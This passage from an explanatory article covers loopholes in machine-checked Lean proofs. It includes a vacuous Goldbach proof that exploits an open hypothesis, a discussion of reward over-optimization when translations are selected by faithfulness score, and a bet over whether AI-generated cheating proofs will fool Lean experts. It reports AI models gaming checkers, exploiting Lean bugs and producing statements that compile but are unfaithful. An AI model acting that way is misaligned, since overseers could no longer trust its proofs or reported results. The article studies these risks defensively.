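The same thing can happen with Goldbach's conjecture if a challenge file lets the solver define which numbers the theorem covers:

```lean
def Covered (_ : ℕ) : Prop := False

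theorem goldbach_covered (n : ℕ) (h : Covered n) :
    ∃ (p : ℕ) (q : ℕ), Prime p ∧ Prime q ∧ n = p + q :=
  False.elim h
```

Comparator would accept this because the challenge left `Covered` open and the proof is valid. The mistake is letting the solver control a hypothesis without requiring a proof that the hypothesis holds where it should.

Ranking made this loophole much worse. A circuit that has to satisfy only a vacuous theorem can be far smaller than any honest one, so an entry that exploits the flaw goes straight to the top, even if only one contestant finds it. In a random sample of honest entries, a flaw like this might never matter.

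The Ethereum Foundation's *Raising machine-checked security benchmarks to advance hash-based SNARKs through agentic collaboration* (2026) announces a later contest, better.codes. It lists zk.golf among the contests that have advanced research and does not mention the loophole. The foundation built better.codes with zkSecurity and Yukon. Contestants use AI agents to raise the level of security they can prove for a problem in coding theory, towards a target of 128 bits. The organizers fix the theorem, its parameters and the checking software, and contestants may edit only a designated part of the project. A comparator and Lean's kernel check each submission.

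The foundation also publishes accepted proofs, with the names of the solver and the AI model. Rivals can build on these proofs and have a reason to look for anything suspicious in an entry that beats their own. These safeguards don't protect against an error in the fixed statement, but a public proof gives more people a chance to notice one.

### Rewarding a translator for faithfulness

Mohammad and Sheikh used the faithfulness score from their probes to improve their translator's output as well as to check it. The translator writes several candidate statements, and the program scores each with eight probes for each type of error and keeps the highest-scoring one. If a candidate scores below 0.78, the program can send the translator the most informative failed probe and ask it to try again.

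| Candidates | Unfaithful translations returned |
|---|---|
| no selection | 19.4% |
| 4 | 10.3% |
| 8 | 8.7% |

With few candidates, most of the gain came from sending back the failed probe. Selection alone levelled off at about 14%. Either the translator sometimes produced no faithful candidate, or an unfaithful candidate sometimes scored higher than a faithful one. The published figures don't separate these causes.

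With over-optimization, the score would keep rising while the translations got worse. There is no sign of this with up to eight candidates, but eight is few, and the paper does not specify who or what judged the final translations. If the same kind of probe judged them, part of the improvement would be automatic, because the procedure selects translations that pass those probes.

This experiment used the score to choose among a translator's outputs and did not retrain the translator. Training on the score would make its weaknesses matter more, because a translator that drifted towards errors the probes often miss, such as wrong number types, would lose little reward. If Lean also accepted statements with these errors more readily, the translator would earn more reward by making them.

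Compiler feedback had a similar effect on the *Beyond Compilation* agent, which wrote many more statements that compiled but failed the judges' review, even without training.

A developer who does train on a faithfulness score should also check samples throughout training with a separate test that isn't part of the reward, preferably one with human readers. If the score rises but results on the separate test don't improve, the translator is probably learning to exploit the score's weaknesses.

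### A bet on the next flawed proof

In the second half of 2026, two specialists bet $256 on whether a flawed AI-generated proof would fool Lean experts within a year. The yes side wins if someone publishes an AI-generated Lean proof of a significant result that passes Comparator, and at least two experienced Lean programmers examine and discuss it but take at least 48 hours to find the flaw. The flaw can be a subtle error in the statement or an exploit of Lean itself. The loser pays the winner's chosen charity.

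Both expect more soundness bugs in Lean and expect some models to exploit them. They disagree about how long an exploit can last under expert scrutiny.

The person betting that it will happen has about eight years' experience in formal methods and also works in computer security. He argues that AI companies have strong financial reasons to train models on theorem proving, since a machine can score every attempt, and that this kind of training regularly produces models that cheat. He thinks it is unclear whether OpenAI's models found their Lean bugs through a deliberate search or while cheating in training. His experience in security makes him doubt that anyone can close every gap. Attackers have, for example, corrupted computer memory by exploiting the physics of the chip, a weakness that no review of the source code would reveal.

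His opponent writes and reviews Lean metaprograms at the Mathlib Initiative. He thinks exploits are brittle, so a term that the kernel wrongly accepts will usually cause problems elsewhere. His main example is the false Collatz proof, which contained a malformed declaration that the elaborator would have rejected. A program could write out every declaration in a project as ordinary source code and check whether the elaborator accepts it. Exploits that change how Lean processes a file need distinctive commands, which a search can find. For a suspected kernel bug, experts can load the exported proof into a fresh copy of Lean and inspect it without running any of the author's code.

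His main worries are the size of the code and a wrong statement on the trusted side. A small exploit is easy to find in a small file but not in 100 million lines. He admits that his analysis hardly covers wrong statements, and this gap seems more serious because all his tests check for abnormal code, while a misformalized theorem is normal Lean.

The Collatz "disproof" came before the bet and would be a poor example of a winning case. It passed Comparator, but the security specialist says that anyone who reviewed it, including Claude, could tell it was a cheat. He expects a later cheat to be harder to spot.

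No proof was known to have met the terms by early December 2026, and the bet runs until at least the summer of 2027. The terms also require somebody to find the flaw, so the optimist would win if there were a false proof but nobody detected the flaw during the whole year.
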